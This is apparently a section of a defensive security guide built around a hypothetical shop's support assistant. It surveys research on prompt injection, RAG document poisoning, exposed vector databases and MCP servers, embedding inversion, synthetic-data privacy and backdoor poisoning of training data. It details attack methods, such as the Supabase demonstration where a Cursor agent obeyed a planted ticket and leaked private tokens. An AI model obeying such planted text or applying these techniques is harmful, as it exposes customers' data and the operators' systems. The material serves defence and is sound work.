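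The competition favoured attackers in some ways. They knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would first have to find out which plugins the shop uses. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. But an attack counted only if the agent concealed it, even though an unwanted refund costs the shop the same either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

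An analyst also can't work out the effect of repeated attempts from the success rate for one. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 for each of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern, since 20 independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would almost certainly have produced a success.

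This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The earlier calculation for repeated attempts, which assumed independence, is therefore too pessimistic for some routes and too optimistic for others. The shop has to test its own refund scenario many times to learn which applies.

Newer models resist these attacks better. On the benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

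A result of 0% still leaves some uncertainty. If one scenario in 50 were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable scenarios about 7% of the time. Gray Swan shares successful attacks with the companies whose models they broke, so later models may be better prepared for familiar attacks than for new ones. The organisers try to counter this by repeating the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August.

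Attacks that beat a strong model tend to work on others too. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. If a shop switches to another provider after an attack, the same malicious ticket may still work on the new model.

### Flaws in public MCP servers

An attacker can also call a plugin's tools directly, without going through a model, if the plugin is open to the internet. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for public MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414. The tests found 68 flaws worth reporting, including database injection and server-side request forgery aimed at cloud credentials.

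He found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. Some used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. Only one scan recorded whether callers could use tools without a credential, and 106 of its 464 servers (23%) allowed it.

Even these figures may be too high for MCP servers in general. Padilla excluded servers that answered his first request with an authentication error, so his sample lacks the best-protected ones. He also left out servers that run locally. He reached a small fraction of the more than 21,000 public endpoints that the search company Censys had found in an earlier scan.

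The tests flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning. This category covers both suspicious instructions in descriptions and tools that changed without notice. To detect changes, the software listed a server's tools, waited 30 seconds or called one of them, and listed them again, but this would miss a plugin that changed a week later.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. A company's inventory of the plugins it depends on can therefore go out of date within days if it includes other people's experiments.

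Public records suggest that most known flaws in MCP software are of familiar types. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries in the public CVE list and found that 24 concerned the protocol. Most of these were critical or high in severity, and most involved command injection, remote code execution or path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder).

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also drew on projects' own security reports and collected 53 flaws in 45 servers. Neither collection shows what share of servers is vulnerable, because both start from flaws that someone had already reported. Both show that a plugin needs an ordinary code review as well as protection against prompt injection.

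### How well do the defences work?

A filter looks for suspicious text before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a plugin's result has the expected form. For example, a field that should contain only yes or no shouldn't contain a sentence. This check takes little computation and is reliable for fields such as prices and dates, but it doesn't help with the body of a ticket, which can contain any text. They also propose watching for commands in results, but honest customers often write requests like "please refund my kettle", so a strict filter would block many genuine complaints.

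Filters and similar safeguards are also weak against persistent attackers. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface was still 57.1% by the 200th attempt, compared with 78.6% without them. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks, designed around a particular defence, easily got past defences that had reportedly stopped every attack.

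Human approval puts a person between the model's request and the plugin. The MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call, and that the application show the arguments first. In the planted-ticket attack, a member of staff could spot the fraud if the screen showed that the order belonged to a different customer. A message that read only "Approve refund?" would be useless, as would a summary from the model, because the planted text could influence the summary too.

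If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and staff take a minute to approve each one, the checks take more than three hours a day, and staff may start approving refunds without looking. The shop could require approval only above £50, but an attacker could then ask for many refunds of £49. A daily limit on automatic refunds would cap that loss.

Narrow permissions work even when an attack goes unrecognised. If the refund plugin checks who owns the order and what they paid, no wording in a ticket can change the result. Adaptive attacks on the model therefore don't help an attacker get past the check, although the attacker could still look for a bug in the code.

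The check prevents the assistant from handling some legitimate requests. Someone who received the kettle as a gift, for example, would have to contact a person. The check also still allows a smaller attack, in which a dishonest customer talks the assistant into refunding their own working kettle.

Another approach separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Dziemian and colleagues argue that training alone is not enough, and call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. CaMeL is one such design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the plugin calls to make. A second model, which cannot call any plugins, extracts facts from untrusted text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against written rules before every call.

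With this design, the planted ticket could not add a refund to the plan, because the first model would never read the ticket. The shop could also require that order numbers come from the customer's account, not a ticket. That rule would guard against planted text changing a value in a call already in the plan.

The design makes the assistant less flexible. It cannot simply follow a request such as "do whatever my last ticket asks", because the steps depend on text the planning model isn't allowed to see. Developers also have to write rules for every plugin, and overly strict rules block useful work. These limits would matter more in a support assistant, where much of the job is responding to what people have written, than in a program that carries out fixed tasks.

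CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant that takes instructions from its owner. But the shop's users are its customers, and one of them may be the attacker, so the refund plugin would still have to check the order and the amount itself.

A simpler form of separation is to restrict plugins once untrusted text has entered the conversation. The application could then block emails to outside addresses or require approval for them. The Model Context Protocol project discusses labels that would help applications apply such a rule, but says that firm guarantees have to come from network controls or sandboxing. The rule would suit an agent that only occasionally reads outside text, but the shop's assistant reads tickets in almost every conversation. The restriction would nearly always be on, and staff would again have to approve every sensitive call.

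## How do databases and document stores let attackers in?

The assistant reads so many tickets because the shop's application searches the document store before each reply. Anyone who can write to that store can influence the model, and read access may reveal what customers have told the shop. The customer database, the logs and any notes the assistant keeps between conversations carry similar risks.

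### How an application finds documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection for relevant text and adding it to the model's prompt. It usually works like this:

1. The application splits each document into chunks, often of about 100 words.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers per chunk.
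3. A vector database stores the vectors, usually next to the original text.
4. When a customer asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the database compares this with the stored ones.
5. The application adds the closest chunks, often five or ten, to the prompt.

A common way to compare vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a chunk's. The database computes q · d by multiplying the numbers at the same position in the two vectors and adding the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

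Suppose vectors had only three numbers, and a customer's question about a kettle that won't switch off became (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Chunk | Vector | q · d | Length | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket that opens with the same question | (6, 8, 1) | 50 | 10.05 | 0.995 |
| Honest ticket about a faulty kettle | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Ticket about a late delivery | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 5 | 0.48 |

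If the application takes the two closest chunks, the model reads both the planted ticket and the genuine one. The formula measures only how similar a chunk is to the query, so the chunk's author and accuracy don't affect its ranking.

### Planting documents

A planted document must rank among the chunks closest to the query, and its text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. It doesn't need to contain a command, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss a ticket stating that the shop refunds faulty kettles without a return.

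PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2025, was the first systematic attack that planted texts in a document store to control a system's answers. They planted five texts per question in stores with millions of passages, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. In the released code, each text begins with the target question, which makes a close match to the user's question very likely.

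That test favoured the attacker, because the application retrieved only five passages and the planted texts could fill all five. But *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 92 successful PoisonedRAG attacks and found that in 91 of them, at least one planted passage would have worked alone.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, asked GPT-5-mini 921 questions after planting one text per question among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. One version of the text was a plain false passage. The other opened with the target question and dismissed the correct answer as outdated. The application retrieved the plain version for about 61.5% of questions and the other for nearly all. Once retrieved, the second version also succeeded more often, 82% of the time compared with 49% for the plain one.

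Newer models are not always harder to fool. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five kinds of planted text, each in a single document, on eight models. The kind that worked best on GPT-5.2 succeeded on 91–99% of questions, depending on the question set, while no kind succeeded on more than 67% with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted the kind that worked best on GPT-5.2 better, but was vulnerable to claims that the right answer was out of date.

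| Experiment | Store | Planted texts per question | Model | Attackers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Millions of passages | 5 | Several | Over 90% |
| Korn, plain text | 2.68 million passages | 1 | GPT-5-mini | 31% |
| Korn, prepared text | 2.68 million passages | 1 | GPT-5-mini | 82% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, best attack | Three public collections | 1 | GPT-5.2 | 91–99% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, best attack | Three public collections | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 69–91% |

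The rows are not fully comparable. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply that contained the false answer as a success, which could include a reply that mentioned it only to reject it. Korn counted an attack as a success only if the reply also failed to give the correct answer. Both studies assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance, which is realistic for the shop, where many customers ask how to return a faulty kettle.

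A large document store offers limited protection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a replication of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. Yet Korn's prepared text almost always reached the model from a store of millions. In a larger store, more documents compete for the top search results, but few will resemble a question as closely as a text that repeats it.

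### Defences against planted documents

Korn found that the prepared text's success depended heavily on the application's design. It succeeded 82% of the time when the application searched once and passed the results to the model, 44% when the model could run further searches, and 24% in a design that wrote code to compare about 2,600 related passages. The last design's lower rate may come from better reasoning or from the larger number of genuine passages, and the experiment can't separate the two.

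A reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and sorts the candidates again, also helps. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested a text similar to Korn's prepared one on a small model, Llama 3 8B. A reranker trained only on honest documents cut the attack's success rate from 85% to about 27%. The success rate of plain disinformation fell only from 37% to 28%, probably because it reads like any other passage. The researchers then designed an attack against rerankers that uses an encyclopaedic style and changes about 1% of the characters. The character changes require access to the reranker, but many rerankers are public.

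Hybrid search combines similarity in meaning with matching keywords. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, used the formula

score = α × v + (1 − α) × b

where v is the vector score and b the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attack planted pairs of documents in a store of 67,941 posts about computer security and needed the application to retrieve both. With vectors alone, this happened in 19 of 50 attempts. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, it never did.

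Attackers who optimised their texts for both of hybrid search's scores succeeded in 20–44% of attempts, though in a smaller store of 2,000 documents. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search retrieved every planted pair even without this optimisation. How much hybrid search helps therefore depends on what else is in the store. It may also do little against a text that repeats the customer's question, since the text and the question share keywords.

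Other defences try to detect and remove planted documents. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that its filter, RAGDefender, reduced attackers' success to as little as 4%. But in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least eight, including RAGDefender's, used planted texts containing the exact target question. They see this as a reason to distrust such results, because a filter can do well by noticing the repeated question, which a real attacker can leave out.

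They removed only the question from PoisonedRAG's texts. The search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations also omitted the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate documents a filter blocks. In their own tests, the first stage of a filter called TrustRAG blocked 24% of legitimate documents. A similar rate at the shop would remove nearly a quarter of its genuine tickets.

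An application can also compare retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. AstuteRAG, which does this, cut the success rate of every attack that Zhurekbay and colleagues tried on GPT-5.2 to 12% or less, but success rates on GPT-5-mini stayed between 31% and 77%. The shop would probably benefit less, because those tests used public facts, and the details of the shop's orders weren't in any model's training data.

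A more dependable option is for the shop to record each document's origin and use it to limit what the document can affect. For example, the application could answer questions about refund policy only from pages that staff wrote, never from customers' tickets. The shop has to determine the origin from the account that submitted the document, because an attacker can write "internal staff note" at the top of any ticket. Kumar and Sahaym ignore whatever a document states about itself for this reason. If an attacker takes over a staff account, its documents will look trustworthy, but the shop can at least find and remove everything that account added.

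### Databases open to the internet

An attacker can change documents directly if the document store accepts changes from anyone. Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, requires no login unless its operator turns one on. In April 2025, UpGuard (2025), a security company, found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet, and 406 of them returned data to an anonymous visitor. Most held mostly experiments. One appeared to belong to a company serving online shops and contained customer-support chats, which the owner had apparently added to improve a chatbot.

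UpGuard also showed in a demonstration that a visitor to an open Chroma database could delete correct documents and replace them with ones that sent users to an attacker's website. An open document store therefore puts the model's answers at risk as well as the data.

FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* repeats a later count by TrendAI, which found 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and December 2025. Different scanning methods may explain part of the increase, and the count doesn't show how many servers returned data. Other products have the same problem. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open Qdrant database with more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining.

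Attackers can sometimes get into a database even when its login is turned on. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) describes a flaw in Milvus, another vector database, which opened an extra network port by default. On that port, a debugging function had a predictable default credential, and outsiders could reach the database's main functions without logging in. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed this. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) warned of a Chroma flaw that let attackers run their own code without an account.

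Test systems make these mistakes more likely. A developer who wants realistic search results may copy the production data store to staging, then open it to the internet so a colleague can try it. The copy contains the same customer complaints, but fewer people monitor it. The shop can prevent most of this by keeping every data store on a private network, requiring a login, keeping the software up to date, and deleting test copies on a fixed date.

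### Recovering text from vectors

Embedding inversion is a way to recover text from its vector. Some companies delete the text and keep only the vectors because they believe nobody can read a list of 1,536 numbers.

Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, reconstructs text from a stolen embedding vector. One model turns the vector into a first guess at the text. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model the victim used and compares the result with the stolen vector. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats. The attacker needs the vector and access to the embedding model, which anyone can buy if it is a commercial service.

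In its best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated that test and got 94%. The rate was only 8% for passages of about 81 tokens with a different embedding model. They also found that the attack worked best on texts of the length it was trained on, and worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

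Even so, the attack recovered some passwords, which have no meaning for an embedding to capture. One version recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, while another recovered none.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested newer commercial embedding models on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of one sentence. These are the shares that the attack recovered exactly, apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces:

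| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions about health | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health questions often used stock phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. The questions were not medical records, and most support tickets are longer than 80 characters. But the attack made at most five corrections, and further corrections might have recovered more text. Training the attack for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined criminal could manage.

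A thief also doesn't need an exact match, since a rough version of a ticket can still reveal a name and a complaint. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require training a new model for each embedding system. The method recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the Enron emails tested. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) shows how to translate vectors from one embedding model's format to another's without matching examples, so keeping the model's identity secret may not protect the text for long.

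One technical defence is to round the numbers in each vector. When Seputis and colleagues reduced each number to 8 bits, search quality barely changed. Text recovery, scored out of 100 by how many word sequences matched the original, fell from 59 to 19 for one collection but only from 36 to 27 for another. They tested rounding against an attack that had not adapted to it. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) identifies a more general limit on defences that alter stored vectors: a vector has to keep the text's meaning to be useful for search.

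Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving vectors the same access controls and retention periods as the text they came from, so when the shop deletes a ticket, it should also delete the vector. With most stolen databases, though, attackers don't need to invert the vectors because the text is stored beside them.

### Database roles and row-level security

The shop's customer database is not directly accessible from the internet, but the assistant can query it. The application's database password gives access to every customer's account, so an application error or a planted instruction could expose one customer's orders to another.

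A database role is an account with a set of permissions. A read-only role can look up records but can't add, change or delete them. Permissions normally apply to whole tables, so a role that can read the orders table can read everyone's orders.

Row-level security controls access to individual rows of a table. An administrator writes a rule, for example that the customer number in a row must match that of the logged-in customer, and the database applies the rule to every query, however the model words it. If the table holds 50,000 orders and the customer has placed three, a request for all orders returns only those three.

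The database has to get the customer's identity from the login system. Some applications pass on the customer number as a setting at the start of each connection. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a query can change an ordinary setting. If the model can write its own queries, text planted by an attacker could get it to switch the setting to another customer's number. It is safer for the application to offer the model a few fixed queries and fill in the customer number itself.

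Administrator roles usually bypass row-level access rules. PostgreSQL does not apply row-level security to superusers or to roles with a bypass permission, and by default it exempts a table's owner too. These exemptions are useful for backups and repairs, but an assistant with an exempt role can read every row.

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated the risk using an invented customer-support service. It built the service on Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, and filled it with dummy data. A developer used the AI agent in the code editor Cursor, and the agent connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server. Row-level security was on, but the agent used a role called service_role, which bypasses it.

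1. The attacker filed a support ticket addressed to the agent. It contained an instruction to read a private table of access tokens and copy its contents into the ticket.
2. The developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets.
3. The agent read the ticket, followed the instruction and queried the private table. The database allowed this because of the agent's role.
4. The agent added the tokens to the ticket as a new message.
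5. The attacker opened the ticket and read them.

The service's human support staff could not have leaked the tokens, because their role had no access to that table. The agent used a 2025 model, and one test with dummy data doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

A Supabase engineer replied that the company had already begun encouraging read-only access in its documentation and had wrapped query results in text that discouraged the model from following commands inside them. The engineer said the published attack no longer worked, but because prompt injection remained unsolved, these measures only reduced the risk. Supabase also advises developers to connect the server to a development project, not production.

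A read-only role would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. The agent could still have read them, so an attacker could have tried to extract them another way, such as through a plugin that sends email. A role limited to the support tables would have stopped the attack before the agent could read the tokens. The shop's assistant needs both limits, along with row-level security that it can't bypass. If it has to record something, such as a new ticket, it can call a separate function that does only that.

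Some developers give strangers far broader access. According to FoxxeLabs, TrendAI found 70 public MCP servers with a tool that lets callers run database queries of their choice.

### Access checks at retrieval

Row-level rules in the customer database don't carry over to the document store, where the shop copied past tickets. When a customer asks about a broken kettle, the application may therefore retrieve another customer's ticket, including an address, and the model may repeat it. UpGuard notes that LlamaIndex, which makes software for RAG, leaked personal data after feeding real users' tickets to its support bot.

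To prevent this, the application can attach a list of permitted readers to each chunk and search only the chunks that the user may read. If it instead finds the five closest chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have none left, even when a permitted chunk ranked sixth. The permissions also have to be updated when they change in the original system, or an employee who moves to another department may still be able to retrieve the old department's files.

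A strict check would limit the shop's assistant to the current customer's tickets, but the useful solutions are in other customers' tickets. Staff could write short repair guides from those tickets and put the guides in the document store in place of the tickets. This takes work, but it keeps customers' personal details out of the store and stops customers from planting text that other customers' conversations will retrieve.

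### Logs and agent memory

When the application retrieves a ticket, it also adds the ticket to a prompt, which the shop logs. Deleting the ticket from the database and the document store does not delete the logged copy. LeakIX reports that recent versions of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let visitors read all conversation histories without logging in. These histories can be valuable to a thief because people often paste passwords and internal documents into chatbots.

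Some assistants also have a memory, a set of notes that the application saves from one conversation and adds to later prompts. The model helps write this document store, so an instruction planted in one ticket can affect later conversations. For example, the assistant might save a false note that customers don't have to return faulty kettles. If all customers share one memory, the note could affect every later conversation about kettles. The shop should keep a separate memory for each customer and record which conversation each note came from.

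Logs and notes should also expire, but not too soon, because investigators need old records. METR took three weeks to discover the theft of its key, so a log that expired after seven days would no longer have covered the start of the incident. The shop could delete the full text of prompts and replies after 30 days but keep a brief record of the time, account, plugin and any refund amount for a year. That record would still show a pattern of suspicious refunds, and a thief who copied it would learn much less about the customers.

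## Does synthetic data make a test environment safe?

The shop's staging system would need much less protection if none of its records described real people, but synthetic data doesn't guarantee this. The shop's generator works from a sample of production tickets, and details from those tickets can survive in its output. Generated text can also contain an attacker's instructions, or change the behaviour of a model trained on it.

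### Four ways to make test records

Suppose Maria Okafor of 14 Elm Road sends the shop a ticket about order 48213: "I came home from a night shift at St Anne's Hospital, and my kettle switched itself on and scalded my hand."

The simplest generator follows rules to fill a template with random values. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) made some of its test records this way with Faker, a software library that generates fake personal details. The shop could instead fine-tune a model on real tickets (continue its training on them) and have it write new ones, or put a few real tickets in an LLM's prompt and ask for more like them. Masked production data is different because each record is still real, with some fields removed or replaced.

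| Method | What Maria's ticket might become | What it can reveal about her |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Kim Wells, order 77120, reports a faulty kettle" | Nothing, unless a developer copied her ticket into the template |
| Model fine-tuned on tickets | A complaint from a hospital worker whose kettle scalded her after a night shift | Unusual details that the model memorised |
| LLM shown real tickets | Her story with a different name and hospital | Anything in the prompt, which the LLM can copy or paraphrase |
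| Masking | Her exact words, signed "Customer 5512" | Her workplace, shifts and injury, which a colleague could recognise |

Masking can also preserve the links between records. If Maria is "Customer 5512" in every ticket, each ticket reveals more about her, and anyone who steals the list matching codes to names can undo the masking. Showing real tickets to a hosted LLM creates a different exposure, because the provider receives each ticket in full, and the gateway may log it, even if the output is harmless.

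### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in the data used to build a model or a synthetic dataset. An attacker who already has Maria's ticket looks for signs that it influenced the synthetic ones. Whether her ticket was included can itself be sensitive, for example if the shop built the dataset only from injury claims. Membership inference is also a useful general test of privacy because, as *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz et al., 2025) points out, protection against it also protects against worse attacks, such as reconstructing a record.

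Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random record from the original data above a random record from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

Meeus and colleagues measured leakage by planting marked records called canaries. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on film reviews or news articles, adding about 500 of 1,000 canaries 12 times each, and had it write a synthetic dataset. Their best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and used the counts to calculate how likely each canary was. It then compared that likelihood with the likelihoods for models trained with and without the canary.

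An attacker who had only the synthetic text scored 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news in the headline results, and at most 0.74 and 0.68 in the detailed results. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model scored at least 0.91. Releasing only the synthetic text therefore gave partial protection.

The design of the canaries affected the results. A model easily memorises a string of odd words but rarely repeats it when asked for a film review. The researchers therefore gave some canaries an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. With 16 copies of each canary, the best of these scored 0.76 for reviews, compared with 0.67 for canaries without the ordinary opening.

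Mitchell and colleagues used a stronger attack. They fine-tuned a second LLM on the synthetic data, then checked whether this had made it better at predicting the canaries. In their main test, a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron generated 100,000 synthetic emails.

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested real records that appeared only once, concentrating on unusual records, which may be at greater risk than average ones.

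| Study | Records tested | Copies of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues | Canaries among film reviews | 12 | AUC up to 0.74 |
| Meeus and colleagues | Canaries among news articles | 12 | AUC up to 0.68 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Real emails | 10 | 12% found, with 1% false positives |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Machine-written emails | 10 | 17–33% found, with 1% false positives |
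| Mitchell and colleagues | Machine-written emails | 3 | 2–3% found, with 1% false positives |
| Sun and colleagues | Unusual real records | 1 | AUC 0.79–0.83 in three of four collections |

The number of copies matters for the shop because replies to a support ticket often quote the earlier messages. One complaint could easily appear ten times unless the shop removes duplicates before training.

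Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the reliability of a match depends on how many of the attacker's candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 tickets, 100 of which were in the data. At the detection rate for real emails, the attack finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 9 others. If only 10 of the 1,000 were in the data, it finds about one and wrongly flags about ten, so a match is weak evidence that a ticket was in the data.

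Sun and colleagues got high scores from single copies, perhaps because their collections were small (about 600 to 5,100 records), although the smallest leaked the least. They chose the best of 32 measures after seeing the results, which favours the attacker. But an attack whose measures were chosen without the evaluation data still scored 0.76–0.79 on the collections that leaked most.

Two other generators, which did not require fine-tuning, scored only about 0.6. But neither put real records in a prompt, so we can infer little from their scores about an LLM that receives Maria's whole ticket in its prompt and can copy it.

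### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output of a program. A generator M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D might include Maria's ticket and D′ might leave it out. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. Delta (δ), often well below one in a thousand, is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

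With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, including Maria's ticket can make any given output at most e^ε ≈ 2.72 times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that her ticket was in the data can end up at most 73% sure. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of the records that weren't in the data can correctly flag at most 2.7% of the records that were.

This is a fairly loose limit on the worst case. Mitchell and colleagues treat leakage equivalent to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, as concerning, because it would let an attacker find 75% of the records while wrongly flagging 25%.

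The guarantee also applies per record rather than per person. If Maria filed five tickets, the protection for all five is only ε = 5, and e⁵ is about 148. The shop can avoid this by treating everything from one customer as a single record. Each new synthetic dataset made from the same tickets also weakens the guarantee, so the shop should generate one and reuse it.

A common way to achieve differential privacy is to cap each example's effect on the model during training, then add random noise to every update. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this reduced the average AUC for unusual records from 0.80 to 0.59.

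Some of the remaining 0.09 above guessing may be luck rather than leakage, because each score came from 100 synthetic datasets and the best of 32 measures will usually beat 0.5 by chance. At ε = 0.5, one attack found 16% of the records with a 5% false positive rate. The privacy guarantee limits this to about 8%, or 14% if replacing a record counts as two changes, so chance probably explains part of that result too.

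Protecting privacy makes synthetic data less realistic. If Maria's is the only ticket about a kettle that switches itself on, a generator with a small ε can't reliably reproduce the problem, because its output can depend only slightly on her ticket. Testers particularly need rare cases like this, so they can write those by hand and use the generator for the ordinary ones.

Noise also slows training. Mitchell and colleagues needed about 2,700 steps to bring a small model to the quality it reached in about 1,200 without noise. They added so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically worthless. The noise still reduced the measured leakage, but some canaries remained above their level of concern. Without ε, readers therefore learn very little from a team's report that it used differential privacy.

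### Poison in training data

The shop might also use its synthetic tickets to train a model, such as one that sorts complaints by urgency. An attacker could then try training-data poisoning, adding examples that teach the model unwanted behaviour. This behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Synthetic tickets that are only kept in the staging document store can't poison a model this way, but they can still carry prompt injection.

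Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large amount of clean data does not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

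At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether one planted from the start survives realistic safety training. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Still, one person could file 250 tickets through the shop's public form, so the shop can't rely on clean tickets to dilute poisoned ones.

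Poisoned content in real tickets would also have to pass through the generator to reach the synthetic data. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model with 8 billion parameters and had it answer ordinary questions to create synthetic data. With standard attacks, the planted content appeared in at most about 1% of the answers, and usually in far fewer. They attribute this to how rarely people ask about the poisoned topic, which came up in no more than 0.24% of the questions they examined.

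This would protect the shop less. Its generator produces text about orders, faults and refunds all the time, so a false claim about kettle refunds would nearly always be on topic.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that spreads more easily. It hides the planted text inside ordinary answers, often after a common phrase, so that the model learns to insert it when writing about something else. With 2% of the training examples poisoned, the planted text appeared in more than half of the synthetic answers in most settings, and in as many as 88%.

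A filter that detects sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of the poisoned examples when the insertion point was random, but only 29% when the attacker chose the point carefully and used an LLM to write a smooth transition. It also flagged about 14% of clean examples. But the attack repeats the same words in many answers, so counting repeated sentences should expose a widespread infection.

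### Traits passed through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
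2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining sequences.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

Later studies disagree about how robust this effect is. Much depends on whether researchers train all the student's weights or only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that takes less compute to train. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and was strongest with adapters of intermediate size.

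*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the second finding by adjusting the learning rate for each adapter size. Students with the smallest adapters then picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. Students that trained all their weights needed far more data to pick up the preference.

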